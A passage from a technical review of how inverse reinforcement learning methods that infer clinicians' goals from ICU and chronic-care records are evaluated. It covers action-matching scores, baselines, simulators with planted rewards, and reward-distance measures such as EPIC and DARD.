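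Researchers next fit the reward on the training patients and compute a policy from it. They usually reserve some of the training patients for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Then, at each step of each held-out stay, the program finds the action with the highest long-run value $Q$ in the patient's recorded state and counts a match if clinicians did the same. Action matching therefore scores the policy, and the reward affects the score only through the policy.

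Action matching ignores how confident a model was. For example, one model might give a patient a 70% chance of receiving a vasopressor, 20% of fluids and 10% of no treatment, while another gives 40%, 35% and 25%. If the patient's doctors gave a vasopressor, both models score a match. Log-likelihood, which many IRL methods maximise in fitting, distinguishes them. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual action, here −0.36 for the first model and −0.92 for the second. If the doctors had chosen fluids, the first model would have scored worse, at −1.61 against −1.05.

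A third common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For vasopressors, it is the probability that the model assigns a higher chance of treatment to a random step where doctors gave the drug than to a random step where they didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the steps are ordered, a model can have an excellent AUC for a rare drug without ever predicting that drug as the most likely action.

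The choice of measure can greatly change how accurate a model appears. *ALPACA* (2026), a simulator for treating Alzheimer's disease, includes a model trained to imitate how clinicians prescribe 17 medications. The model predicted a patient's whole combination correctly in 19.9% of cases, but it was right about 91% of individual medications. Most of the 17 are absent from any one prescription, so much of the 91% comes from correctly predicting "no". The F1 score excludes these correct "no" predictions. It was 0.487 over all prescriptions pooled, but 0.104 when each medication counted equally, because the model rarely predicted the rare ones.

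### Scores that come from routine

In most hours of a hospital stay nobody changes the treatment. Suppose a patient stays 100 hours and clinicians change the treatment in 10 of them. A rule that always repeats the last treatment matches 90 hours and misses every change. A model that scores 92% may have predicted 89 of the quiet hours and 3 of the 10 changes, which is a poor account of how the clinicians made decisions. (Leaving an infusion alone can be a deliberate choice too, but the record looks the same if nobody reconsidered it.)

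Short time steps make it even easier to match clinicians' decisions by repeating the current treatment. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) inferred a reward for taking patients off ventilators and for dosing the sedative propofol. They used ten-minute steps, and their policy matched 99.7% of the ventilation decisions. But they kept only patients who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, which is 144 steps. If a patient comes off once in that time, repeating the current status would be right more than 99% of the time. The current status was also one of the 13 features that described the patient, so the model could copy it.

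The same habit dominates in chronic disease, where clinicians rarely stop a drug that is working. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, modelled the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis with a decision tree, and found that the patient's previous treatment took over much of the tree. They then split the prediction into two parts:

$$P(a \mid s) = \left(1 - p_{\text{switch}}(s)\right)\mathbb{1}[a = a_{\text{prev}}] + p_{\text{switch}}(s)\, P(a \mid \text{switch}, s)$$

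Here $p_{\text{switch}}$ is the probability that the clinician changes the treatment, and the last factor, trained only on visits where a change happened, gives the probability of each new treatment. Splitting the prediction this way, with a further model for the first prescription, raised the AUC for arthritis from 0.920 to 0.949. It didn't help for sepsis (0.869 before, 0.868 after), where staff adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously and there is no distinct moment of switching. Even when it doesn't improve the fit, the split lets a researcher report separately how well a model predicts whether treatment will change and what it will change to.

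A policy that has learned to repeat its last action can score well on held-out data and fail in use. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) documented this in simulated control tasks, where policies cloned from a history of observations tended to repeat their last action. Removing this tendency in a simulated walking task raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296. With patients, the same fault could go unnoticed because repetition scores well on held-out data.

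Some recent studies change what counts as a decision. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) deals with children on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The dataset doesn't timestamp interventions, so the researchers counted an action whenever a control setting changed by more than a threshold set by physicians. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) observes that most decisions about septic patients happen in stable states, where any reasonable action leads to much the same outcome, and a minority are pivotal. It identifies the pivotal decisions by finding where the treatment of patients who did well differs from that of patients who did badly, and gives them more weight in learning. The same weights could also be used when scoring predictions.

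Reporting each kind of action separately is simpler. For insulin infusions in intensive care, *Insulin4RL* (2026) reports a cloned policy's AUC as 0.942 for stopping the infusion, 0.912 for lowering the rate, 0.897 for raising it and 0.824 for doing nothing. The policy was worst at predicting when staff would leave the infusion alone, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

Because of these problems, a matching score means little without baselines. Always predicting the most common action shows how much of the score comes from imbalance. Always predicting the previous action shows how much comes from persistence. Behavioural cloning shows how much a model can predict from the same patient data without any reward. Cloning is the baseline IRL papers include most often, but it can't replace the other two, because a cloned policy may do little more than repeat the last dose.

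### Scores with and without a reward

Yu and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum of seven terms and inferred only the weights. The terms included stable vital signs, coming off the ventilator, staying off it, staying on it, and having to go back on. Of 707 admissions, they used 566 for training and 141 for testing. Two ventilation states and four sedative levels gave eight possible actions, and the policy derived from the inferred weights matched 53.9% of clinicians' decisions.

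They also trained policies on fixed weights. Three randomly chosen sets matched 23.5%, 14.1% and 17.2%, while equal weights on all seven terms matched 53.5%. A gap of 0.4 points is tiny for 141 test patients. The test set contains about 150,000 steps, but steps from the same patient are too similar to count as independent evidence.

Yet the inferred weights were far from equal, ranging from 0.02 for going back on the ventilator to 0.28 for staying on it. Yu and colleagues noted how much the weights differ and concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and avoiding additional hours on the ventilator. The equal-weights policy fits about as well but implies no such priorities. One of the random sets was much closer to equal weights than the inferred set was (a total difference of 0.30 against 0.58), but it matched less than half as many actions.

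The published weights suggest that the matching score may depend mostly on whether staying on or staying off the ventilator has the larger weight, and may only weakly constrain the other weights. Staying off has the larger weight in all three random sets, the two tie in the equal-weight set, and staying on has the larger weight in the inferred set. The text calls the staying-on term a cost, but the printed formula adds it to the reward, so it's unclear whether the large inferred weight represents a wish to shorten ventilation or a willingness to prolong it.

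Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's 2020 study had a harder prediction task, with 25 possible combinations of vasopressor and fluid dose every half-hour. A cloned policy matched 73.7% of held-out actions. IRL that used this policy as a warm start matched 71.1% with a flexible neural-network reward and 64.4% with an interpretable reward. The interpretable reward used only five measurements, each divided into three ranges, and gave a score to each of the 243 combinations of ranges.

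Adding a reward lowered the score, and making the reward readable lowered it further. If matching decisions were the goal, the cloned policy would be the right choice, but it has no reward to validate. The interpretable reward scored lowest but was the most useful for checking aims, because it was the only one simple enough to show to an intensivist. It's also hard to know how much of the 71.1% comes from the reward, since the policy already matched 73.7% before the inference began.

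The researchers looked beyond a single accuracy figure because clinicians chose some actions far more often than others. When the models were wrong, they usually predicted a neighbouring dose, which strict matching counts as just as wrong as the opposite treatment. Most of the serious errors came at high doses of vasopressors and fluids. In these decisions, clinicians must weigh substantial harm from the drug against the danger of low blood pressure, so they may reveal the most about what clinicians care about.

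Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on daily decisions in MIMIC-III. Their method learns a policy and a reward together. It fits the policy to the recorded actions, as cloning does, and penalizes differences between the reward implied by the policy and the reward it is learning. On ventilator decisions, every method had an AUC between 0.904 and 0.920. Cloning scored 0.916 and their method 0.917. The highest score, 0.920, came from an imitation method that doesn't produce an explicit reward.

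With four possible actions (ventilator or not, antibiotics or not), the reward seemed to help. The reward-based method matched 75.4% of actions, compared with 70.0% for cloning. Tying a policy to a reward makes it less likely to fit quirks of the training patients, which can improve prediction even if the reward is not the clinicians' own.

### Retraining a policy on the inferred reward

Chan and van der Schaar also tested the inferred reward separately from the policy learned with it. They discarded that policy and trained a new one on the logged data, treating the inferred reward as the true one. The new policy matched 87.5% of ventilation decisions, compared with 89.1% for the original, and had an AUC of 0.904. On the four-action task, it matched 71.8% of decisions, below the original but slightly above cloning.

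This is a better test than action matching because the new policy learns from the reward, not directly from the clinicians' choices. A reward that had contributed nothing to the original score would probably have done much worse. Still, any equivalent reward would do equally well, including the trivial reward $\log \pi$.

Retraining a policy on the inferred reward alone matters most when the original policy is more flexible than the reward. In one version of their method, Chan and van der Schaar made the reward a weighted sum of the patient's measurements so that they could read the weights, and blood pressure got the largest. They point out that the policy in this version was still an unconstrained neural network. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the weights, and retraining on the weighted sum alone would give stronger evidence.

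Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, used a version of retraining that gives weaker evidence. They inferred a reward for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, trained a policy on it, and scored the policy with the same reward. The total rose over 200 rounds of training, which shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that clinicians care about the inferred reward, because a policy trained to maximise any reward should score better on it.

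Lim and Lee also scored the policy with a hand-written reward, close to 1 when a standard clotting test is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. The policy's total under this reward rose too. This is stronger evidence because the policy's inputs didn't include the clotting test, although the responses to each dose came from a model fitted to the records, not from real patients. They then trained a second policy on the clotting reward and found that both policies earned similar totals under the inferred reward. They took this as a sign that the clotting test strongly influences clinicians' dosing. It may, but two policies can earn the same total while dosing individual patients quite differently, and Lim and Lee did not report how often either policy matched the clinicians.

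### Two opposed rewards with the same score

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, inferred two rewards that matched clinicians' decisions equally well but differed on what is good for a patient. They used 9,404 MIMIC-III intensive-care stays of adults who received at least two treatments for hypotension in the first 72 hours. They divided each stay into two-hour windows and grouped doses of fluids and vasopressors into four levels each, from none to high, giving 16 possible actions. In each of five rounds, they used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

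Their method assumes that clinicians choose a treatment for the condition it will lead to, so the reward scores the patient's predicted next state. It has several steps:

1. Train a model to predict a patient's measurements two hours later under each possible treatment. Sicker patients get more treatment, which can make treatment look harmful, so the training gives more weight to cases where the clinicians' choice was unusual for that patient.
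2. Train a cloned policy on the recorded actions.
3. Train a policy and a reward against each other. The reward learns to tell the clinicians' results from the policy's, and the policy learns to earn more of the reward.
4. During the first half of this training, penalise the policy for departing from the cloned one. The penalty starts high and shrinks steadily to zero.

Chang and colleagues ran this with two kinds of reward. The linear reward is a weighted sum of the measurements. The curved reward, a generalised additive model, also adds up one contribution per measurement, but each contribution can follow any curve. It can therefore favour a middle range, which is what clinicians want for most vital signs.

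| | Linear reward | Curved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out actions matched | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure | Slightly better the higher it is | Better above 65 mmHg, worse again above 100 |
| Systolic pressure | Better the lower it is | Better the higher it is, even near 200 |
| Lactate | Better the higher it is | Much worse above 2 |
| Consciousness score | Better the lower it is | Better the higher it is |
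| Treatments its policy gave | Fluids only | Fluids and vasopressors, at higher doses than clinicians |

The linear reward implies that doctors treating low blood pressure prefer a lower systolic pressure and a patient closer to coma. No clinician would accept that, but the linear reward was ahead on action matching by 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. All seven methods compared, including behavior cloning, scored between 72.0% and 74.8%.

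Part of the trouble is that a linear reward can only keep rising or keep falling as mean pressure increases, so it can't represent a preference for a mean pressure between 65 and 100. Chang and colleagues believe that the linear model compensated by flipping the signs of the weights on measurements correlated with the badly fitted one. For example, mean and systolic pressure usually rise and fall together. If both are on a common scale, a weight of +1.0 on the mean and −0.4 on systolic pressure gives nearly the same total as +0.6 on the mean alone. A negative systolic weight can also offset some of the excess reward that the linear model gives to very high mean pressures.

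Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the wrong sign, because these patients come from the same hospital and their systolic and mean pressures move together in the same way. The error would show in patients whose pressures diverge, such as older people with stiff arteries, who may have a high systolic pressure and an ordinary mean. A program that used the linear reward to recommend treatment could also change one pressure without the other, which rarely happens in the records.

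Much of the accuracy comes from the cloning penalty. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty alone, the accuracy of the curved reward's policy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. That is only about twice as good as chance, since random guessing among 16 actions would match about 6% of decisions. Removing other parts of the method, such as the shaping term or the noise added to the inputs, lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

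That doesn't prove the reward was useless. Without the penalty, the policy starts far from anything the clinicians did, where the model of patients' responses is unreliable, so training may never have recovered. The penalty also vanishes halfway through training, and the finished policies did slightly better than cloning, especially with small training sets, so the reward may have added a little. But the linear reward, with its wrong signs, beat cloning by just as much, so a gain of a few points over cloning isn't evidence for a reward either. A useful control would keep the cloning penalty and replace the inferred reward with a scrambled one. If accuracy hardly changed, the inferred reward would have contributed almost nothing.

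The linear policy's neglect of vasopressors also raises a question about its score. If the policy that matched 74.8% of actions never gave a vasopressor, then clinicians gave one in at most 25.2% of windows, since each of those windows was a miss. All the matches would fall on the four fluid levels without a vasopressor, so at least one of those four actions would account for 18.7% or more of all windows. Always choosing that action would beat the 12.9% from the ablation. Alternatively, the score and the treatment pattern may come from different points in training. Chang and colleagues warn that early stopping, which keeps the policy from the point where it matched best, can produce good accuracy on its own.

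Scoring a policy only on states that clinicians reached hides the consequences of its bad decisions. For the patient with a pressure of 58 at ten o'clock, the linear policy gives fluids, the clinicians give a vasopressor, and the policy loses one point. At noon the pressure is 70 because of the vasopressor. At that pressure the policy recommends no change in treatment, which matches what the clinicians did, and it may keep matching them for the rest of the day. If the patient had received the policy's treatment instead, they might still have been hypotensive at noon, and the policy would have had to choose the next treatment for a state that its own decision had caused, which the score never includes.

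Chang and colleagues conclude that researchers need rewards that experts can read and correct, because the offline scores don't separate a sensible reward from a perverse one. Even their curved reward assigned high values to a systolic pressure of 200, a heart rate of 20 and oxygen levels that are too low. They attribute the systolic and oxygen errors to artefacts of the method. The accuracy of 74.7% did not reveal any of these errors, which they could recognise because they knew the medicine.

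### What a high or low score can rule out

A high score can rule out very little, as the linear reward shows. A low score also has several possible explanations, although it looks more decisive.

Clinicians don't always do the same thing for patients whose records look the same. If they give a vasopressor in 60% of such cases and fluids in 40%, no policy that sees only the record can match more than 60%. The highest possible score is the average, over all the states in the test set, of the most common action's share:

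$$\text{best possible match} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Benac and colleagues make the same point about fitting a reward. When identical recorded states are followed by different actions, there is a limit to how closely any policy can match the recorded decisions. In their invented example of treatments A and B, where the dataset omits blood pressure, the limit is 75%.

Missing observations are one reason for such variation, and clinicians' ordinary leeway in choosing doses is another. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tested how well a patient's state predicts the next doses in sepsis, and found low correlations between predicted and actual doses, particularly after several hours. Fluids were harder to predict than vasopressors, perhaps because the vasopressor dose is so often zero. The study also notes that a range of doses probably has a similar effect on a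 given patient. Two doctors with identical aims could then give the same patient different amounts of fluid, and a model with the right reward would mispredict one of them. In *ALPACA*, nearly all the uncertainty in the prescribing model came from variability among patients (a variance of 0.133) and hardly any from the limits of the model itself (0.003). If that breakdown is right, a better model or more data of the same kind would not have raised its 19.9% by much.

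Matching can also fail to credit the true reward for capturing this variation. Suppose clinicians are soft-optimal and choose three treatments for some kind of patient 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The true reward's policy gives exactly those probabilities, and its most likely treatment matches 50% of actions. A wrong reward whose policy gives 90%, 5% and 5% also matches 50%. The average log-likelihood is higher for the true reward (−1.03) than for the wrong one (−1.55), so log-likelihood is the better measure for rewards based on the soft-optimal model.

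The limit on prediction accuracy is unknown for real patients, so a well-trained cloned policy gives the most practical estimate of it. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's 71.1% looks quite good next to the 73.7% from cloning, though mediocre on its own. Percentages from different studies aren't comparable, because choosing among 25 actions every half-hour, among 16 every two hours and between two each day are different tasks with different limits.

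The gap between a reward's policy and cloning tests the restrictions that the researcher has placed on the reward. Without any restrictions, some reward always reproduces the cloned policy exactly, so a gap would only mean that training had fallen short. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's interpretable reward is based on the assumption that clinicians care about five measurements and three ranges of each. Its drop from 71.1% to 64.4% is evidence that this omits something that matters to clinicians. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspected this too, because the misses were concentrated at extreme doses, where doctors may consider many other factors.

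Even then, the test evaluates everything that went into the policy together, including the transition model, the definition of the patient's state and the training. Yu and colleagues first tried a simpler IRL method, which never converged on a policy. They blamed features tied to the length of stay and the number of intubations, which depend partly on factors such as bed shortages, so the failure wasn't evidence about what doctors wanted. The results for their three random sets of weights are ambiguous. A match of 14% suggests that doctors weren't pursuing that reward, but training on those weights was also slow and unstable, so the policies may not have been the best ones for their rewards. To reject a reward because of a low score, a researcher has to show that the policy maximizes it, for instance by checking in a simulator that no other policy gets a higher reward.

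## Simulated patients with a planted reward

Hospital records don't include the clinicians' reward, but a researcher can create records for which the reward is known. The researcher invents a reward, simulates clinicians who pursue it, and gives an IRL method the resulting records as if they came from a hospital. The planted reward then serves as the answer key. The usual steps are:

1. Build or borrow a simulator that draws a patient's next state after each treatment.
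2. Choose a reward, such as −0.3 for each unit of tumour volume and −0.7 for each unit of side effects.
3. Compute the policy that the reward implies. In a small simulator, value iteration does this exactly. It starts with a guess at each state's long-run value, recalculates each value from those of the states that could come next, and repeats until the values stop changing.
4. Treat simulated patients according to this policy, and save their states and treatments.
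5. Run the IRL method on the saved records, without the reward.
6. Compare the inferred reward with the planted one.

Unlike action matching on held-out records, a simulator also lets the researcher treat new simulated patients with any policy, so that the policy's own choices determine which states come next.

### Hand-built simulators and Medkit

Several studies use a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that Oberst and Sontag designed by hand. It tracks heart rate and systolic blood pressure at three levels each, oxygen at two, glucose at five, and whether the patient has diabetes. The clinician can switch antibiotics, a vasopressor and a ventilator on or off, which gives eight actions. Counting the treatments already running, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 8 = 1,440 states. In the version that Chang and colleagues used, a stay lasts at most 20 steps. A computer can find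 the best policy for any reward exactly, but the simulator leaves out drug doses, lactate and urine output.

Other simulators follow a tumour. Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated tumour volume $x$ and side effects $z$ under a treatment $a$ that is either given (1) or not (0). The volume depends on the last five steps:

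$$x_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} x_{t-i} - 2.5\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_{t-i} + 2.5 + \text{noise}$$

One treatment in five steps keeps the tumour near its recent average, more treatments shrink it, and with none it grows. Side effects rise with more treatments and fall with none. Tomorrow's tumour volume also depends on earlier volumes and treatments, so a doctor who knows only today's volume can't predict it.

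Hand-built simulators are easy to understand but leave out much of patients' complexity. In *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021) argued that such simplifications are unlikely to carry over to realistic settings. They built Medkit from patient data, training neural networks on records from hospital wards and intensive care units to predict how measurements change after each treatment. Programs that generate synthetic records usually model patients and clinicians together, so users can't change the clinicians' aims separately. Medkit models them separately. It has no built-in reward, so the user writes one, computes a policy for it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and generates records from that policy.

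To check realism, the Medkit team trained a prediction network on synthetic ward patients and tested it on real ones. The network scored between 0.88 and 0.96 when trained on patients from three of the four patient models, and between 0.56 and 0.67 when trained on patients from the simplest. A learned simulator can still get treatment effects wrong. This matters less for testing IRL than for recommending treatment, because the planted reward is still the right answer within the simulator even if the simulated drug effects are unrealistic. However, simulated patients may make the problem easier than real ones would.

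Recent medical simulators are often built instead to train or test AI agents that question patients and make diagnoses. *ClinVerse* (2026) simulates each patient in two layers. One has only what a patient could report, and the other has the full case from the health record, including the diagnosis and examination results that the doctor agent has yet to uncover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) comes closer to a planted reward by using synthetic cases with a known utility function and best policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares learned rewards with a known one, including in an insulin-dosing task, but it learns them from preferences between pairs of imagined histories, not from logged treatments. The sepsis simulator is still used for IRL. *Reward Transfer from Inverse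 Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller version to study how well a reward learned in one environment can guide treatment in another.

### Recovering two weights

Bica and colleagues planted a reward that was a weighted sum of the next step's tumour volume and side effects, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects represent cautious doctors, who mind side effects more than the tumour, while swapping the weights represents aggressive doctors. The researchers trained a policy for the cautious weights with $\gamma = 0.99$ and used it to generate records for 10,000 patients.

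Their method, counterfactual IRL, uses a patient's whole history to predict the tumour volume and side effects after each possible treatment. It corrects for doctors choosing treatments according to how the patient is doing. The reward is a weighted sum of these predictions, and the method adjusts the weights until its policy leads to about the same discounted totals of tumour volume and side effects as the doctors' policy.

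Over 10 training runs, counterfactual IRL came closest to the planted weights. A variant that used the history but made predictions without the correction also put more weight on side effects, but its weights varied much more from run to run. A variant that used only the current measurements failed to recover the weights. Its policy matched 62.5% of the simulated doctors' actions, compared with 77.8% for the variant with the history and 81.8% for counterfactual IRL.

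The failure probably has the same cause as the errors in the transition model discussed earlier. Without the last five steps, the variant can't estimate how much of a change in the tumour comes from earlier treatment, and its prediction errors carry over into the weights. With real patients there would be no planted weights to check against, and the same variant's 70.1% match with clinicians' antibiotic decisions in MIMIC-III might look respectable on its own.

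This is good evidence that ignoring history can ruin an inferred reward, but weaker evidence that counterfactual IRL recovers clinicians' aims, because the planted reward had exactly the form that the method assumes. Since the scale of a reward doesn't affect the best policy, the method only had to find two signs and one ratio. The ten runs also seem to have used the same 10,000 patients. If so, the spread in their results reflects chance in training and doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different sample of patients.

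The researchers reported recovered weights only for the cautious doctors. A method biased towards weights like −0.3 and −0.7 would pass that test. They also trained policies for aggressive and evenly balanced doctors, and counterfactual IRL had the best return and action matching there too. But it would have been more convincing to show that the recovered weights swap when the planted ones do.

### Nearly equal returns from different rewards

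Chang and colleagues planted two rewards in the sepsis simulator. Each sums contributions from the four vital signs in the patient's next state. In the curved reward, normal values earn 0 and abnormal ones lose points, for example 1.2 for low systolic pressure and 0.6 for high. The linear reward rises or falls steadily with each vital sign. It is highest for a slow heart rate, low blood pressure and high glucose, which makes no medical sense, but the researchers wanted only a known answer. They generated 5,000 stays with the optimal policy and added a pure noise feature to make the task harder.

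They then compared methods that infer a linear or a curved reward from either the current state or the next one. The table gives each policy's return (its total discounted planted reward) and the distance between the inferred and planted rewards.

| Inferred reward | Planted linear, γ = 0.9: return | Distance | Planted linear, γ = 0.5: return | Distance | Planted curved, γ = 0.9: return | Distance |
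|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, next state | 1.698 | 0.016 | 0.343 | 0.343 | −6.449 | 0.471 |
| Linear, current state | 1.690 | 0.051 | 0.343 | 0.358 | not reported | not reported |
| Curved, next state | 1.682 | 0.073 | 0.344 | 0.195 | −0.894 | 0.282 |
| Curved, current state | 1.670 | 0.210 | 0.342 | 0.234 | −0.931 | 0.358 |
| Simulated clinicians | 1.708 | 0 | 0.345 | 0 | −0.883 | 0 |

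With the planted linear reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, all four policies earned 98% or 99% of the clinicians' return. Yet the least accurate of the four rewards was 13 times as far from the planted reward as the most accurate. Returns alone would have made the four rewards look about equally good.

At $\gamma = 0.5$, where clinicians care little about anything more than a few steps away, the linear methods earned 0.343 against the clinicians' 0.345, even though they inferred rewards that favoured low glucose when the planted reward favoured high. This is possibly because the treatments have little influence on glucose over a step or two. If treatments can't change a vital sign, it adds the same amount to the value of every option, so how much clinicians care about it can't be inferred from their decisions. The returns are also hard to interpret without a random policy for comparison. The worst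 of the eight methods in the full comparison still earned 0.316, so treating patients at random might not have done much worse.

When the planted reward was curved, the linear method's return fell to −6.449, far below the clinicians' −0.883. In the hospital data, a linear reward had matched as many decisions as a curved one. The problem appeared in the simulator because the policy's own treatments determined the states that followed. But a good return did not guarantee an accurate reward. At $\gamma = 0.5$, both curved methods came within 0.001 of the clinicians' return, although their inferred rewards were at distances of 0.345 and 0.421 from the planted one. The linear method's distance was 0.547, and its return was clearly worse.

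### How far apart are two rewards?

Regret is the best possible return minus the return of a policy trained on the inferred reward. For the least accurate reward in the first pair of columns, it is 1.708 − 1.670 = 0.038 if the simulated clinicians are optimal. Regret measures how much return is lost by using a wrong reward, but it also includes errors in training the policy, and it applies only to the environment in which the researcher measured it. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme example in which every action leads to a random next state, so all policies earn the same return and regret is zero however wrong the reward is.

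The alternative is to compare the rewards directly. Chang and colleagues shifted each inferred reward to average zero, then rescaled it by the factor $a$ that minimised

$$\sum_j \sum_v c_j(v)\,\left|f_j(v) - a\,\hat f_j(v)\right|$$

Here $f_j(v)$ is the planted contribution of vital sign $j$ at value $v$, $\hat f_j(v)$ is the inferred one, and $c_j(v)$ counts how often the value occurs in the simulated records. A reader can see which vital sign's inferred contribution is wrong and by how much. But competent clinicians keep patients out of dangerous states, so those states are rare in the records and errors about them get little weight. Rescaling also doesn't remove reward shaping.

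The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping first. It computes $m(x)$, the average reward for leaving state $x$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar m$, the average of $m$ over random states. It then replaces each reward with an adjusted one:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

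Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward changes the three averages together by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

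The three vasopressor rewards from the theory section all predict that clinicians give the drug 90% of the time. If every combination of state, treatment and next state is equally likely in the sample, the EPIC distance from the drug-averse reward is 0.54 for the drug-liking reward and only 0.09 for the neutral one. EPIC separates the rewards because they lead to different decisions once the drug's effect changes. An IRL method could therefore reproduce the simulated decisions perfectly and still recover a reward 0.54 from the planted one.

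In one experiment, Gleave and colleagues had a simulated object move around a wall to a goal. Two versions of adversarial IRL each trained a policy alongside the reward, and these policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward (returns of −5.43 and −5.05, against −5.19). But new policies trained from scratch on the two inferred rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. This failure could be predicted from the inferred rewards' large EPIC distances from the true reward, which were 0.57 and 0.78 when the sample came from random actions. Rewards learned from direct labels or from comparisons between histories had EPIC distances of at most 0.07 and produced good policies. The adversarial IRL result is another reason to train a new policy on an inferred reward before trusting it.

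EPIC can miss errors in a reward where the sample has no data. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the expert's routes, which almost never pass that spot, and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random routes. Hospital records resemble the expert's routes, so a comparison over recorded transitions may miss a large error in the inferred reward for a dose that clinicians never gave.

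Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found the opposite problem with EPIC. It draws next states without regard to the current one, so its averages include impossible events, such as a patient in deep shock who is well half an hour later. An inferred reward can take almost any value there, because the training data contain no such case. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a transition model. In one test, a reward that was right on every possible step and random on impossible ones had a distance from the true reward of about 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. In a robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward that led to poor policies as closer to the truth than one that led to good policies, while DARD ranked them correctly.

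DARD's accuracy depends on its transition model, which in medicine would have to come from the same records, and errors in that model can make different rewards look alike. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. Half-hourly hospital data may have this problem, since many patients barely change between steps.

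The trajectory alignment coefficient compares rankings instead of values. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed it to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between pairs of histories. In a simulation, the planted reward can supply the preferences:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ counts the pairs that both rewards rank the same way, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the inferred reward, and $Y_0$ counts those that tie only under the planted one. If the inferred reward agrees on seven of ten pairs, disagrees on one and ties on two, the coefficient is $6/\sqrt{10 \times 8} = 0.67$. A coefficient of 1 means identical preferences on every pair, and −1 means complete disagreement (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two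 Acts*, 2026).

Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the histories go on indefinitely and start from the same distribution of states. Hospital stays end, so the shaping terms add an amount that depends on the final state and may change the coefficient. The coefficient also depends on which histories are compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored rewards on 500 histories saved at different stages of training a policy on the true reward. These should include both poor and good decisions, which makes them a fairer test than pairs in which every patient received excellent care.

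### Several inferred rewards and no true one

With real patients, a researcher may have three or four inferred rewards but no true reward to compare them with. The researcher can use the same measures to compare any two of the inferred rewards, but these comparisons mostly reveal errors and can't confirm that a reward is right.

EPIC and DARD satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two inferred rewards is at most the sum of their distances from the clinicians' own reward, which nobody knows. If two inferred rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the clinicians' reward. But two rewards that are 0.01 apart can both be far from it, so the earlier suggestion to trust the largest group of similar rewards needs separate support. A simulation could provide some by showing how often the planted reward falls in or near the largest group.

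Rescaling is more awkward without a planted reward. For their hospital data, Chang and colleagues chose the scale that made each measurement's highest and lowest contributions match as closely as possible between two models. This makes their graphs easier to compare, but it doesn't show how strongly clinicians care about a measurement. Researchers can compute regret in both directions by training a policy on each reward and scoring it under the other, as Lim and Lee did with their inferred and hand-written heparin rewards. Large losses show that the rewards would lead to different care, at least in the patient model.

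The trajectory alignment coefficient needs only a person's preferences. Suppose two patients both recover from low blood pressure within one step, one on a vasopressor and one without it. The drug-liking reward ranks the patient on the drug higher (−0.1 against −2.3), the drug-averse reward ranks that patient lower (−6.7 against −5.3), and the neutral reward ranks them equally. A clinician's preference between the two patients could therefore distinguish the three rewards, which no number of recorded decisions could do, provided the clinician is comparing the histories and not guessing what usually happens next. The evidence so far that the coefficient helps people comes from an easier setting, a study by Muslimani and colleagues in which 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between rewards for a simple game. Access to the coefficient raised their success rate by 41%.

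### From the simulator to the hospital

A method that fails in a simulator like these has little chance with real patients, so simulations are good for ruling methods out. Success in a simulator is less likely to transfer, because the published simulations make several things easier than they are in a hospital. A fair simulation would remove these advantages, first one at a time and then together.

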